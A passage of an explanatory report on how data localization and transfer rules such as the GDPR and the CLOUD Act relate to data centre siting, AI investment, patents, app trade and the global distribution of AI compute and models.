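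The estimates also changed between versions, though more in size than in overall pattern. In a January 2026 draft with 195 countries and 63 adopters, Kässi and Lehdonvirta estimated 0.61 extra sites a year in the consumer-facing half. That was less than half the April figure, but a larger increase relative to that sample's lower mean. The high-GDP result was the strongest in the January draft, but by April it was significant only at the looser 10% level.

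European Union member states make up a large share of the adopters, and all are at level 4, mostly because of a single law. They are closer to one experiment than to 27, but the standard errors treat each country as a separate case. Anything else that happened to European data centres after 2018 could therefore affect the estimate more than the number of countries suggests.

*Regulating the cloud*, a master's thesis at Aalto University supervised by Lehdonvirta and advised by Kässi, applies a similar design to new "availability zones", the groups of data centres from which the largest cloud companies serve a region. It found that strict transfer laws were not followed by more of these zones, either overall or in the richer and larger economies. The thesis suggests that cloud companies choose sites based on energy, scale and existing networks, and meet transfer rules through contracts and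 internal procedures.

Both results can be right if smaller operators, rather than the large cloud companies, built the extra sites. The larger study cannot show who invested. But small operators are unlikely to have increased capacity fivefold, which is another reason to doubt that figure. The Digital Economic Security Lab, where this research is based, has published its ratings of the laws and a list of cloud zones from 2006 to 2025, so others can rerun at least part of the comparison.

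Many factors besides data rules determine where data centres go. Papadakis and Savona (2024) find in *The Uneven Geography of Digital Infrastructure* that data centres are concentrated in leading digital exporters such as the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. A few small countries that specialise in financial services and are known as tax havens have the most data centres per person. The United States reached its position with no general limit on sending personal data abroad.

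Kässi and Lehdonvirta estimate that, without the strict laws, the consumer-facing adopters would have had about 22% fewer data centres by 2024, assuming the laws caused the whole estimated difference. Their 15% figure for all adopters deserves less weight because it is based on an average effect that they cannot distinguish from zero.

### Less computing overall, more of it at home

Earlier research found that companies subject to the GDPR reduced their use of data and computing, which seems to conflict with a rise in data centres. Kässi and Lehdonvirta reconcile the two with a simple model in which a transfer rule acts as a quota.

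A firm can rent computing abroad at a price pR per unit or do it locally at pL. The law requires it to do at least a share w of its computing locally. If local computing is as cheap as foreign computing or cheaper, the firm would do everything at home anyway, and the law changes nothing. If local computing costs more, the firm does only the required minimum at home. The average price of a unit is then

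p = pR + (pL − pR)w

A stricter law raises w and so raises p. To see how much computing the firm still buys, suppose its revenue is K × C^a. C is its total computing, K reflects the size of its market and the value of its data, and a is a number between 0 and 1, so that each extra unit earns less than the one before. The firm keeps buying until the last unit earns exactly what it costs:

a × K × C^(a − 1) = p

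Solving for C gives

C = (aK / p)^(1/(1 − a))

Total computing, C, is therefore proportional to p^(−1/(1 − a)), so it always falls when p rises. Local computing is w × C, where w is the local share. A stricter law raises w but lowers C, so local computing can rise or fall.

Suppose a = 0.5, so that total computing is proportional to 1/p². Suppose also that foreign computing costs 1 per unit and that a new law raises the required local share from 0.1 to 0.4.

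| Local price (pL) | Average price (p), before and after | Change in total computing | Change in local computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.03 to 1.12 | Down 15% | More than triples |
| 6 | 1.50 to 3.00 | Down 75% | None |
| 8 | 1.70 to 3.80 | Down 80% | Down 20% |

When local computing costs 30% more than foreign computing, the law raises the firm's average price per unit by about 9%. The firm uses slightly less computing in total but moves a good deal of it home, so the country gains computing. When local computing costs eight times as much as foreign computing, the firm cuts its total use so much that the 40% it must keep in the country is less computing than the 10% it kept there before. In this example, the country gains computing only if the local price is less than six times the foreign price.

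The model also accounts for the gap between large and small economies. A firm with a bigger market or more valuable data uses more computing, so the same change in w moves more of it. Local capacity also has a fixed cost, which firms can spread over more customers in a large market. A small country with expensive electricity may end up with the compliance costs but hardly any data centres.

It is debatable how much the data support the model. The model was built to explain patterns the study had already found, so its fit with those patterns is not an independent test. It does yield one new prediction, that the response should be stronger where local computing is cheaper. In line with this, the study found a larger rise in countries that generate more electricity. But most of these countries also have a high GDP, and the study acknowledges that it cannot separate the effect of electricity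 generation from that of GDP.

The local price of computing, pL, depends on the kind of computing. Storing bank records may cost only slightly more in one country than in another, but training a large AI model may be nearly impossible in a country that cannot buy the right chips, which is like having a very high pL. The economic model includes only one kind of computing, but its logic implies that a single law could move ordinary data processing into the country that passes it while reducing the AI work that firms do with the same data.

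### Who runs the buildings

A government that wants data kept at home so it can control it needs to know who operates the data centre as well as where it is, because other states claim authority over their own companies abroad. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) examined 775 finished and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth a combined $360 billion. They counted a company as the operator if it ran the site or sold cloud services from it.

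American companies ran 18% of the projects, but these tended to be large and made up 48% of the total value. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of value was 56%. Local companies outside China accounted for 11% of the value of all projects. Chinese companies had 5%, most of it inside China.

The researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the value. Excluding that part raises the American share from 48% to about three-quarters. Richardson and colleagues think the gap may lead them to understate the American role, but it is also plausible that they overstate it. Their initial list of well-known operators had ten American companies, twelve Chinese ones and four from elsewhere, so small local firms were easier to miss. Their standard search question also asked about partnerships with large companies, which may have favoured deals with the American giants. The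 48% is therefore rough, though American companies would still account for about half of the value even if every unidentified operator were local.

The researchers also estimate how much of the world's computing capacity the American government could claim some authority over. They take an outside estimate that 54% of capacity is on American soil and add 48% of the remaining 46%, which gives 76%. This applies the 48% from their sample to every other country, including China, where public information is scarce and American operators are probably rarer. They accept that the 76% estimate may be too high.

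Local operation would not end the dependence either, because every AI project in the sample that disclosed its chips used American designs. A strict law also does not guarantee that a country can build what it requires. Russia, which requires companies to store its citizens' data in the country first, had the highest rate of reported setbacks, at 36% of its projects, for reasons ranging from scarce resources to regulation.

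### How the CLOUD Act reaches data abroad

The best-known law that reaches data abroad through the company holding it is the American CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act) of 2018. It grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft kept on a server in Dublin. American investigators had a warrant for the emails, but Microsoft argued that the warrant did not extend to Ireland, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. While the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress changed the law so that a provider under American jurisdiction must hand over data it controls, wherever that data is stored.

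Investigators serve the order on the company, whose staff retrieve the data, so they don't have to enter the foreign data centre or ask the country's government for help. A German hospital that keeps its records in Frankfurt with an American cloud provider meets any duty to store them in Germany, but an American court can still order the provider to produce them. The hospital would be much less exposed with a German provider that had no business in the United States, because a foreign company with enough business there can also fall under the act.

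Under the act, American investigators normally need a judge to approve a warrant, based on evidence of a crime, before they can read the contents of messages stored abroad. A provider can challenge an order that would force it to break another country's law, but the act sets out a procedure for this only where that country has a data-access agreement with the United States, as the United Kingdom and Australia do. Elsewhere, a court may weigh the conflict under older legal principles. The GDPR does not recognise a foreign court order as sufficient on its own to justify handing over data unless an international agreement supports it, so a provider can face contradictory duties.

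Customers can protect their data with encryption. S&P Global, a financial information company, considers control of the encryption keys crucial to a data owner's legal and operational control. If only the hospital has the key, the provider can hand over nothing but scrambled text. But, as with transfers under the GDPR, encryption protects stored records much better than records a model is processing.

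Cloud and AI companies now sell products that promise governments more control. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI reviewed such products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud division and OpenAI. It found that they increase domestic control over infrastructure, data and the running of models, but often change the form of a country's dependence on foreign suppliers without ending it.

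### From a data centre to a training cluster

A new data centre adds to a country's AI capability only if it contains suitable chips, and many sites that hold payroll files or shop accounts have none. One machine or a small group of them can run a model to answer a user's request, and a provider can add machines as demand grows. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips in constant communication, and often hundreds of megawatts of power or more. By comparison, the consumer-facing adopters in the data centre study were each adding an average of 17.3 MW a year before their strict laws, spread over about four sites.

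Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, took a census of where the public can rent AI chips. They covered nine cloud companies, three each from the United States, China and Europe, and recorded which chips each offered in each of its "cloud regions", or clusters of linked data centres. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they counted 225 regions, of which 132 had AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries. Twenty-four of the countries had at least some chips suitable for training, while the other nine had only chips suited to inference. Brazil was the only country in South America with any AI chips in these clouds, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

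An earlier round of this census led to the terms "Compute North" for countries equipped for training, "Compute South" for those equipped mainly for inference, and "Compute Desert" for the rest (Cruzes, 2026, *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure*). The labels can make the first group look more uniform than it is. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* explains that the method identifies which types of chip are available in a region but not how many. A region with a few dozen training chips therefore counts the same as one with a hundred thousand. A customer can train some model in any of the 24 countries, but most of them may be unable to support a frontier model.

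The census also leaves out government supercomputers and the clusters that companies build for themselves, where developers train some of the largest models. It may therefore miss training capacity in some countries and make others look more capable than they are.

A snapshot of where chips are also does not show whether data rules affected the pattern. Testing that would require comparing yearly counts of AI chips by country with the dates of the laws. Until somebody assembles those counts, the content of the rules is the best guide to their effect. A hospital, for example, can comply by running a finished model in the country, wherever the developer trained it, and this requires only a cloud region with inference chips.

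## How data rules affect AI firms, investment and trade

Economists have studied whether data rules affect the apps that AI firms export, the patents they file and the money they raise. Most of these studies concern the GDPR, and together they suggest that it slowed some AI activity in Europe, probably modestly. They are much weaker evidence about localization, because limits on sending data abroad are only one part of the GDPR, which regulates nearly everything a company does with personal data.

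### Foreign apps and the data they collect

The developer of a foreign app can use its users' data to personalise the app and train its algorithms. If a country restricts sending data abroad, the app may work less well there and lose users. Sun and Trefler (2023), in *The Impact of AI and Cross-Border Data Regulation on International Trade*, tested this on the 35,575 most popular mobile apps from 2015 to 2020, counting the people in each of 84 countries who opened each app at least once a month.

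The study measured how much AI an app used by having a language model compare the app's description with each AI patent its developer owned. An app scored highly if many of those patents matched what it did. When the study replaced the matches with random ones, the effect of AI disappeared, so the score reflects more than how many patents the developer owned.

A developer that attracts foreign users for other reasons may also be able to afford more AI. To account for this, the study predicts an app's AI use from the developer's country and the app's category. AI should be most common where the country has cheap AI inputs and the category relies heavily on AI, as social networks do and games mostly don't.

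The 2023 draft found that AI raised an app's foreign users by 2.67 log points, a factor of about 14 (e^2.67). Later versions put the effect much lower. Chen (2025), in *Discussant Comments on The Impact of AI and Cross-Border Data Regulation*, summarises it as a tripling, and a version with 27,727 apps gives 1.26 log points, a factor of about 3.5. The estimated factor fell by three-quarters between drafts, so it depends heavily on the sample and method. In every version, however, strong restrictions in the user's country cut the effect of AI by about half.

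Transfer rules explain only part of that halving. The 2023 draft estimates the effect of AI in a given country as

effect = β − a × T − b × D

β is the effect with no barriers. T scores the country's rules on data transfers and local storage, and D scores its other barriers to digital trade, such as limits on streaming and advertising or a duty to open a local office. Both scores come from an OECD index that runs from 0 to 1. To get the headline figure, the study takes the highest T among the 25 largest economies (Indonesia's 0.16) and the highest D (Egypt's 0.13) and adds up the losses.

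| | 60 countries | 25 largest economies |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI with no barriers (log points) | 2.58 | 3.01 |
| Loss from the strictest transfer rules | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Loss from the strictest other barriers | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Cut in the number by which AI multiplies users, all barriers | 43% | 49% |
| The same cut, transfer rules alone | 12% | 28% |

Transfer rules alone therefore reduce the effect by roughly an eighth to a quarter, which is still a substantial loss for a developer. The larger figure is also for a hypothetical country with Indonesia's transfer rules and Egypt's other barriers. For Egypt, the hardest hit of the 25 countries, the estimated reduction is about 40%.

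Sun and Trefler add that autocracies have the tightest restrictions, which is true of the two scores combined but not of transfer rules alone. Indonesia, which they class as a democracy, has the strictest transfer rules of the 25. Egypt and Turkey, which they class as autocracies, have the same transfer score as Germany.

The study compares apps of the same category in the same country and year, so a general preference for local apps cannot explain the result. A policy that particularly affects AI-heavy apps, such as China's blocking of Facebook, could still explain it. Chen asked whether cybersecurity laws and sector rules outside the index also matter. She also pointed out that a developer may use open-source or licensed AI, which a count of its own patents misses. American social networks and Google's apps had an early start and become more useful as more people join. The study predicts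 the most AI in their country and categories, so its estimate of AI's effect may include some of the popularity they owe to these advantages. Dropping the tenth of observations with the most foreign users lowered the 2023 estimate from 2.67 to 2.35, so the result does not depend on a few very large apps, but smaller apps in the same categories may have similar advantages.

If the lost users switch to a local app, its developer gets their data, as a government pursuing industrial policy would want, but nobody gains if they stop using such apps. Chen raised the possibility that trade is diverted to local apps, which the 2023 draft does not test.

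Li, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation*, tracked Apple's App Store for 26 months around the GDPR's introduction and found that leading foreign apps gained on native ones in EU countries. Their evidence favoured a demand-based explanation over a supply-based one, with users who trusted the law to protect them more willing to try a foreign product.

Sun and Trefler's estimates, by contrast, imply that digital barriers in the EU countries they list reduce an average AI-using foreign app's user numbers by between 18% and 27%. Both results can be true because the GDPR applies to local and foreign apps alike, so it can reassure users about foreign apps without putting those apps at a disadvantage, whereas the OECD index counts only rules that discriminate between local and foreign apps. The App Store study also measures foreign apps' gain relative to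 native ones, which can occur even when both lose users.

A more widely cited app study reaches a gloomier conclusion but is less reliable. It reported that a third of apps left Google's Play Store around 2018 and that the number of new apps fell by half, and it attributed both changes to the GDPR. *Innovation and the GDPR*, a February 2026 review by Martin and von Grafenstein, gives reasons to doubt that explanation. Google was purging low-quality apps at the time and had changed its review process, Apple's store had no comparable wave of exits, and Europe accounted for less than 18% of the Play Store's app revenue.

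### AI patents before and after the GDPR

Patents are a more direct measure than app users of where people develop AI. *Data-Biased Innovation* (Frey, Presidente and Andres, 2024) sorts AI patent applications from 57 countries and 76 industries between 2010 and 2021 by how much data the technology needs. It classes deep learning as data-intensive. The data-saving group includes systems built on written rules, Bayesian methods, training on synthetic data, and transfer learning, which adapts a model trained for one task to another.

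One study compared patent applicants that depend heavily on EU markets with those that don't, before and after the GDPR. The more exposed applicants filed more data-saving patents and fewer data-intensive ones, and EU-based firms accounted for most of this change. Total AI patenting in the EU also appears to have fallen, while established companies strengthened their position.

These shifts are small. Martin and von Grafenstein report a 1.6% rise in data-saving patents among EU companies, a 1.5% fall in data-intensive ones and a 1.1% fall in all AI patents. *How Has GDPR Affected AI Innovation?*, a blog post that quotes the researchers, gives the first two as percentage points instead, which could mean a larger relative change. Either way, American companies kept a wide lead even in data-saving patents.

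The categories are also dated. Adapting a large pretrained model to a new task is transfer learning, so it counts as data-saving, even though the original model was trained on an enormous amount of text. A European firm that turned to such methods after 2018 may have come to depend on data-intensive models built elsewhere. The sample ends in 2021, before chatbots made adapting pretrained models the usual way to build AI products.

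Yoon (2025), in *Privacy Protection Laws, National Culture, and Artificial Intelligence Innovation Around the World*, also finds a negative effect. The study compares rates of AI innovation in countries affected by the GDPR with rates elsewhere, before and after the law's announcement. Innovation fell in the affected countries relative to the others. The decline was larger where the national culture is averse to uncertainty or accepts steep hierarchies, and smaller in individualist cultures.

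The GDPR did not apply until May 2018, so any inventors who reacted to the announcement were reacting to what they expected. Aversion to uncertainty would plausibly strengthen such a reaction. But national culture is correlated with wealth, language and industrial structure, and most of the affected countries belong to a single bloc that shared many other shocks. The cultural pattern is therefore weaker evidence than the overall fall.

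*The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation*, a student thesis by Rydfors, however, found no significant change in AI patenting or in the share of data-saving methods when comparing Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands with Canada and Israel from 2011 to 2021. With only five countries, the test would probably miss an effect of 1% or 2%. Canadian and Israeli firms also sell in Europe, so the GDPR applied to firms in the comparison group too.

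The broadest case that EU regulation does no harm comes from *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a London School of Economics discussion paper by Tomić and Dragičević (2026). They used 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office and concluded that the GDPR, the Green Deal and the AI Act did not suppress innovation. Their best-known figure, from a regression across 33 countries from 2005 to 2023, attributes about 2% of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States to regulation. In the same regression, fragmented capital markets, the mix of industries and public research funding each explain between a third and a half of the gap.

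The 2% figure is based on an OECD index of product market regulation, which measures how far a country's rules hold back competition. The index hardly covers data protection, so the figure is not an estimate of the effect of data rules. The shares in the regression also add up to about 155% because the factors overlap, so no single share measures one factor's separate contribution to the gap.

To assess the GDPR, the discussion paper counts patents in computer security and cryptography. EU applications grew by 23% between 2015–17 and 2019–22, while US applications grew by 47%. Patents with applicants or inventors in several countries, which the researchers treat as higher in quality, grew by 71% in the EU and 44% in the United States. But the GDPR requires companies to secure personal data, so it should raise demand for these inventions. It might instead discourage patents for systems that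 learn from personal data.

Tomić and Dragičević also built a "synthetic EU", a weighted mix of other economies that closely tracked the EU's privacy patents before 2018. Afterwards, the real EU fell 4.6 percentage points below it. To judge the gap, they repeated the exercise for each of the 11 other economies, as if each had adopted the GDPR. The EU ranked third of the 12, which gives a p-value of 0.25. With only 12 economies, the lowest possible p-value was 1 in 12, or 0.08, so the test could not have met the usual 0.05 threshold.

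More useful evidence on AI comes from their test of the AI Act, in which EU applications for core AI patents were 98% higher in 2021 than their 2016–20 average, compared with 79% for American applications. The EU did not adopt the AI Act until 2024, so these figures cannot show its effect, but the GDPR had been in force for three years by 2021. The GDPR cannot have crippled AI invention in Europe if applications nearly doubled. It could still have reduced them by the estimate of about 1% from Frey and colleagues, because such a small change would not be visible amid such rapid growth.

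### Investment, cloud use and the advantage of size

AI start-ups need a lot of outside money, and Europe has long had less venture capital than the United States. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, examined deals from 2014 to 2019. They took the change after the GDPR in data-heavy European industries, subtracted the change in less data-dependent European industries, and then subtracted the same difference for the United States. This removes effects that were equal across all European start-ups, or across data-heavy start-ups on both sides of the Atlantic.

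In exposed European industries, financing rounds with American investors but no EU ones fell by 19.2% relative to this benchmark. American investors also became less likely to lead a group of investors or to invest alone, and the lead investors in completed rounds were closer to the companies they backed. European founders may thus have lost funding, along with some of the scrutiny and contacts that an experienced American lead investor brings.

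The 19.2% figure covers one type of deal across all data-exposed industries, so it does not mean that European AI start-ups raised a fifth less. Some American investors may also have joined European ones instead of investing without them, and the data stop about a year and a half after the law began to apply. Martin and von Grafenstein review other estimates, in which monthly EU deals fell by 22% to 25% relative to American deals and earlier trends. Venture investment in the EU kept growing until 2021, so these are estimates of slower growth.

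Use of cloud computing followed a similar path. According to the review, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, found that by 2020 European customers of a global cloud provider stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing than its American customers, relative to trends before the GDPR. They concluded that the law had raised the cost of data by about 20%. (The paper has since been revised.)

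Martin and von Grafenstein accept that a gap probably opened but not that the GDPR caused it. The largest falls were among manufacturers, which have less reason to depend on personal data than software companies do. AI also uses a lot of cloud capacity, and American investment in AI more than doubled between 2018 and 2020 while Europe's stagnated. They also reject the 20% estimate because it assumes the GDPR makes storing data more expensive than computing with it, when the law regulates both.

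The reviewers expected modest effects and first called their paper "Much Ado about Little?". They concluded that the harm to innovation was significant, though they rely heavily on surveys because few econometric studies measure innovation directly. In 2024, 52% of companies surveyed by the German digital industry association Bitkom said the GDPR obstructed their use of AI. The research institute ZEW put the figure lower, at 24% of firms in Germany's information economy, up from 13% in 2020. Companies that dislike a law have reason to blame it for failed projects, so the trend in these answers is more informative than their level.

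The burden may also fall unevenly, which affects who can build AI as well as where. Martin and von Grafenstein describe research on companies that sell voice-recognition AI. Those with large stores of their own data did better after California's 2018 privacy law, apparently because it became harder for rivals to buy data. A study of 11 large American financial companies found that those with more business in Europe later invested more in AI, perhaps because the GDPR had forced them to organize their data. A start-up with no customer data would not benefit in this way.

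### Why the effects of the GDPR are not the effects of localization

The GDPR requires a lawful ground for each use of personal data and limits later uses to the original purpose. It also requires companies to document what they do with data, gives people rights to see and delete their data, and allows fines of up to 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These rules and the GDPR's conditions on transfers abroad began to apply on the same day in May 2018, so a study that compares Europe before and after that day measures their combined effect.

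Limits on data transfers probably account for little of the GDPR's cost to firms. The directive that the GDPR replaced had restricted transfers since the 1990s, which is why the EU's highest court could strike down the first data agreement with the United States in 2015. Martin and von Grafenstein list three main innovations in the GDPR: duties scaled to risk, new procedures for reducing legal uncertainty, and much higher penalties. None is a new limit on transfers, although the higher penalties make it costlier to break the old limits. Frey and Presidente, in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, found that the law reduced the profits of companies targeting European consumers by raising their costs. Such companies would have to pay for consent forms, audits and lawyers even if their data never left the EU.

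Localization could even help some firms. Under the GDPR, a start-up in Berlin that wants to train a model on its customers' messages needs a lawful ground for the training, wherever its computers are. A law that only required localization would let it train freely on a computer in Germany, and might stop an American rival from moving similar data to the United States. The start-up would lose access to cheaper computing abroad but gain some protection from competition. We cannot tell which effect would be larger from the fall in AI patents or venture deals after the GDPR.

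Even the overall effect of the GDPR is hard to estimate because the American AI boom gathered pace in the same years and was strongest in industries that use a lot of data. Comparing more exposed industries with less exposed ones, as Jin and colleagues do, therefore doesn't fully remove the boom's effect. Some of the shortfall in American investment in Europe may be due to investors finding better AI companies at home.

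The court's 2020 judgment against the second EU-US agreement offers a cleaner test of transfer rules, because it immediately removed a major legal route for sending data to the United States but left the rules on consent and documentation unchanged. Comparing AI firms that had relied on that route with similar firms that hadn't would come much closer to isolating the effect of transfer rules. Among the AI studies covered here, only Sun and Trefler's estimates a separate effect for these rules, and it concerns who uses apps rather than who can build AI.

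### Simulating closed data borders

*Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025), by the OECD and WTO, simulates several scenarios in which every country changes its data rules at once. The OECD estimates that if all economies fully restricted their data flows, world GDP would fall by 4.5% and exports by 8.5%. If they all adopted open regimes with safeguards instead, GDP would rise by 1.77% and exports by 3.6%.

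The researchers begin with trade costs, estimating how much countries' exports fall as their scores rise on the OECD's index of digital trade barriers, which Sun and Trefler also use. Moving from requiring safeguards to requiring case-by-case permission adds 0.04 to a country's score. The researchers translate that increase into a rise in export costs of 12% for data and information services, 23% for other business services and 1.6% for computer equipment.

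The researchers next add trust to the model. Customers may buy more from abroad if they believe the law protects their data, so safeguards in the model can raise what people are willing to pay. The researchers estimate the size of this benefit from an online questionnaire that 85 businesses completed. On average, the businesses expected open safeguards to raise their data management costs by 9.5% and their sales by 13.5%. The researchers multiply their estimated changes in trade costs by the ratio of sales to costs in these answers.

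They then feed both changes into the WTO's model of the world economy, which uses 2017 data. When trade costs rise, fewer firms can export profitably, and those that still do charge more. Their customers include other firms, so the losses spread through supply chains.

| Scenario | Trade costs | Willingness to pay | World GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every country requires case-by-case permission | +6.9% | −3.5% | −4.5% |
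| Rival blocs require it of each other | +1.4% | −0.8% | Down more than 1% |
| No country has rules on data flows | −2.3% | −3.4% | Down nearly 1% |
| All adopt open or pre-approved safeguards | −1.5% | +1.5% | +1.77% |

In the third row, abolishing all rules on data flows makes trade cheaper, which on its own would raise GDP. The model produces a loss only because trust also falls, and the size of that fall depends on the guesses of 85 businesses. About a third of respondents said they did not know what the costs or benefits would be. Safeguards may be better than no rules at all, but this result is weak evidence for that.

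The trade costs are uncertain too, because the method assumes that 0.04 points from a data rule cost exporters as much as 0.04 points from any other digital barrier. In the full sample of Sun and Trefler's 2023 draft, a point of transfer restriction did about a quarter as much damage to AI apps as a point of other barriers. Among the largest economies, it did about three-quarters as much. If the same is true of trade in general, the simulations overstate the harm. The OECD and WTO say the scenarios are hypothetical and not meant to measure the impact of today's rules precisely.

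The estimates are much smaller for localization requirements alone. Removing all existing ones would raise world GDP by 0.18%, and by more than 1% in low-income countries. If every country required local storage but allowed copies to leave, GDP would fall by less than 0.1%. A ban on transfers in finance, telecommunications and information technology, combined with local storage, would reduce GDP by 0.5%, and extending it to all sectors would reduce GDP by nearly nine times as much. Most of the loss in the model therefore comes from blocking cross-border transfers, with very little due to local storage requirements.

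None of these figures measures AI capability. In the simulation, data rules change the cost of trading, customers' trust and the price of managing data. The simulation does not treat data as training material, so its results would not change if an AI model became worse at reading Portuguese because Brazilian text could no longer leave Brazil. It also does not distinguish a server that stores invoices from a cluster of AI chips. A country could lose several per cent of its GDP in the simulation while its laboratories kept training frontier models on public text, and another could gain from freer trade but still lack the chips to train one.

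## Why the most capable models are trained where they are

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts AI models, which the studies of apps, patents and investment did not. Using a database kept by the research group Epoch AI, it credits the United States with 50 notable models released in 2025 and China with 30. South Korea came third with five, four of them from the electronics group LG. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each.

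Epoch AI's staff pick notable models by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or heavy citation, so the count measures influence as much as capability. A model counts for every country where one of its authors works, which may not be where the developer trained it. The web version, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), gives 59 American and 35 Chinese models instead of 50 and 30, which barely changes the ratio. It doesn't explain the new figures. The original count used a snapshot from 12 February 2026 and came with a warning that Epoch AI keeps adding older models, which is the likely reason for the increase.

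OpenAI, Google and Alibaba made 42 of the 95 models in the original count. The geographic distribution of models therefore depends largely on where a few companies developed and how they got their chips.

### Two maps that don't match

If data-flow barriers strongly influenced where capable models come from, regions with more barriers should tend to produce either more models or fewer. Stanford HAI has figures for both barriers and models by region. The model column below covers every release that Epoch AI has documented, including small and little-known ones.

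| Region | Localization measures through 2024 | AI models through 2025 | State-backed AI supercomputers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia and Pacific | 77 | 1,179 (849 from China) | 112 (85 in China) |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 71 | None counted | None listed |
| Europe and Central Asia | 66 | 666 | 44 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 44 | 74 | 3 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 36 | 2 | 8 |
| South Asia | 24 | 21 | 2 |
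| North America | 3 | 1,743 (1,618 from the United States) | 41 |

A region's rank by number of measures is almost unrelated to its rank by number of models. The correlation between the two rankings is about −0.14, where 1 would mean identical orders and −1 opposite ones. East Asia has many measures and many models, sub-Saharan Africa has nearly as many measures but no counted models, and North America has only three measures and the most models. Yet Canada, which is in the same region and has a long record in AI research, produced only one notable model in 2025.

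The count of 321 measures is crude. It includes conditions on transfers as well as outright storage requirements, so it is not comparable with the 96 explicit localization measures that the OECD found in early 2023. It also weights a ban on exporting all personal data the same as a rule about company accounts. The regional totals do not adjust for the number of countries either. Sub-Saharan Africa has 48, so its 71 measures average about one and a half per country, the same as in the United States and Canada. Part of the contrast between the two regions therefore comes from comparing many small states with two large ones.

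The model count is also incomplete, because Epoch AI's data leave out the smaller language models built by African researchers, such as AfriBERTa and EthioLLM. Including them would raise the region's count above zero, but the region would still not be near the frontier.

Even so, the comparison shows that localization doesn't reliably produce or prevent strong AI, since China and Africa both have localization rules but only China has strong AI. It doesn't show how Chinese AI would have developed under looser rules. The cumulative number of Chinese models rose from 151 to 849 between 2022 and 2025, soon after the data laws of 2021, but ChatGPT's release in late 2022 also set off a boom in many countries. Causation may also run the other way, since a country with a large digital economy has more data worth regulating.

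### Compute, money and people

The distribution of computing power matches the distribution of the most capable models much better. Using customs records and estimates of domestic production, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made in China. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 何映辰 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成*. China's share is around 18% when measured by number of chips instead of performance, because China relies more on weaker chips.

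Frontier training also needs chips in one place. In July 2026, Epoch AI was tracking just over 60 of the largest AI data centres, finished or under construction, and only three were in China (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI studied, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one. These estimates are very uncertain. Epoch AI puts smuggled chips at about a third of China's total compute through 2025, but its range for them is the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip.

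The American lead is smaller than compute alone would suggest. The United States has roughly seven times China's compute but less than twice as many notable models. The website *US vs China*, citing the Stanford index, puts the best American model 2.7 percentage points ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, on a ranking based on users' preferences between answers. The gap is wider on harder work. In July, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that it broke into a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, against six or seven for the strongest closed models. (The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full capability.) Chinese developers have evidently got more out of each chip than their American rivals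 on everyday tasks, but that advantage shrinks on the most demanding ones.

The gap in money is wider still. American companies received $285.9 billion in private AI investment in 2025, while *US vs China* puts the figure for Chinese companies at $12.4 billion. That ratio of 23 to 1 exaggerates the difference in spending, because private investment excludes state funds and what companies like Alibaba spend from their own revenue. Still, Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms have about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Some of this money is a result of capability as well as a cause, because investors and customers go to whoever has the best model.

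Talent alone explains less. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per capita, about 110 per 100,000 people, but neither is among the countries with notable models in the 2025 count. China leads the world in AI publications, citations and patents, and it produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33 in 2021. The United States still has the largest pool of AI talent. Arrivals have fallen 89% since 2017, but such a decline takes years to shrink the existing workforce.

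Data rules may influence these inputs too. The best example is the fall of about a fifth in one type of American venture deal in Europe after the GDPR. An effect of that size cannot explain the gap between Europe's two notable models in 2025 and America's 50. Poorer access to capital and compute probably explains much more of it, including in Britain and France, which have plenty of researchers.

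### Can a protected market build capability?

The best argument that barriers help a country's AI industry is based on China's example. If a country keeps foreign services out, local companies gain the users. Those users generate data that foreign companies can't get, the data improve the products, and revenue from the products pays for better models. Each step is plausible, but the argument leaves open how much of this chain depends on data rules.

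The strongest evidence concerns the data step. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, studies Chinese companies that sell facial recognition to the police. A police contract may give a company access to more video and identity records than any private firm could gather. The company can then reuse what it learns, since an algorithm trained to find a suspect in a crowd can also identify employees at an office door.

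A police contract also brings money and prestige, so comparing companies before and after they win one would not isolate the value of the data. The economists instead compared companies that won contracts with data-rich police agencies to companies that won contracts with data-poor ones, classifying agencies by their number of surveillance cameras. Both kinds of contract bring revenue and a government customer, but only the data-rich ones bring much video. Companies with data-rich contracts went on to release substantially more commercial software than the others. This is good evidence that government data helped Chinese facial recognition firms, although agencies with more cameras may also have been better customers in other ways.

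The companies benefited because the state gave them access to its records, which a government can do whether or not it lets other data leave the country, so it does not follow that localization helped them. A government that bars data exports but keeps its own records closed gives local developers no additional data. The study also measured how many products companies released, not whether those products were the best in the world.

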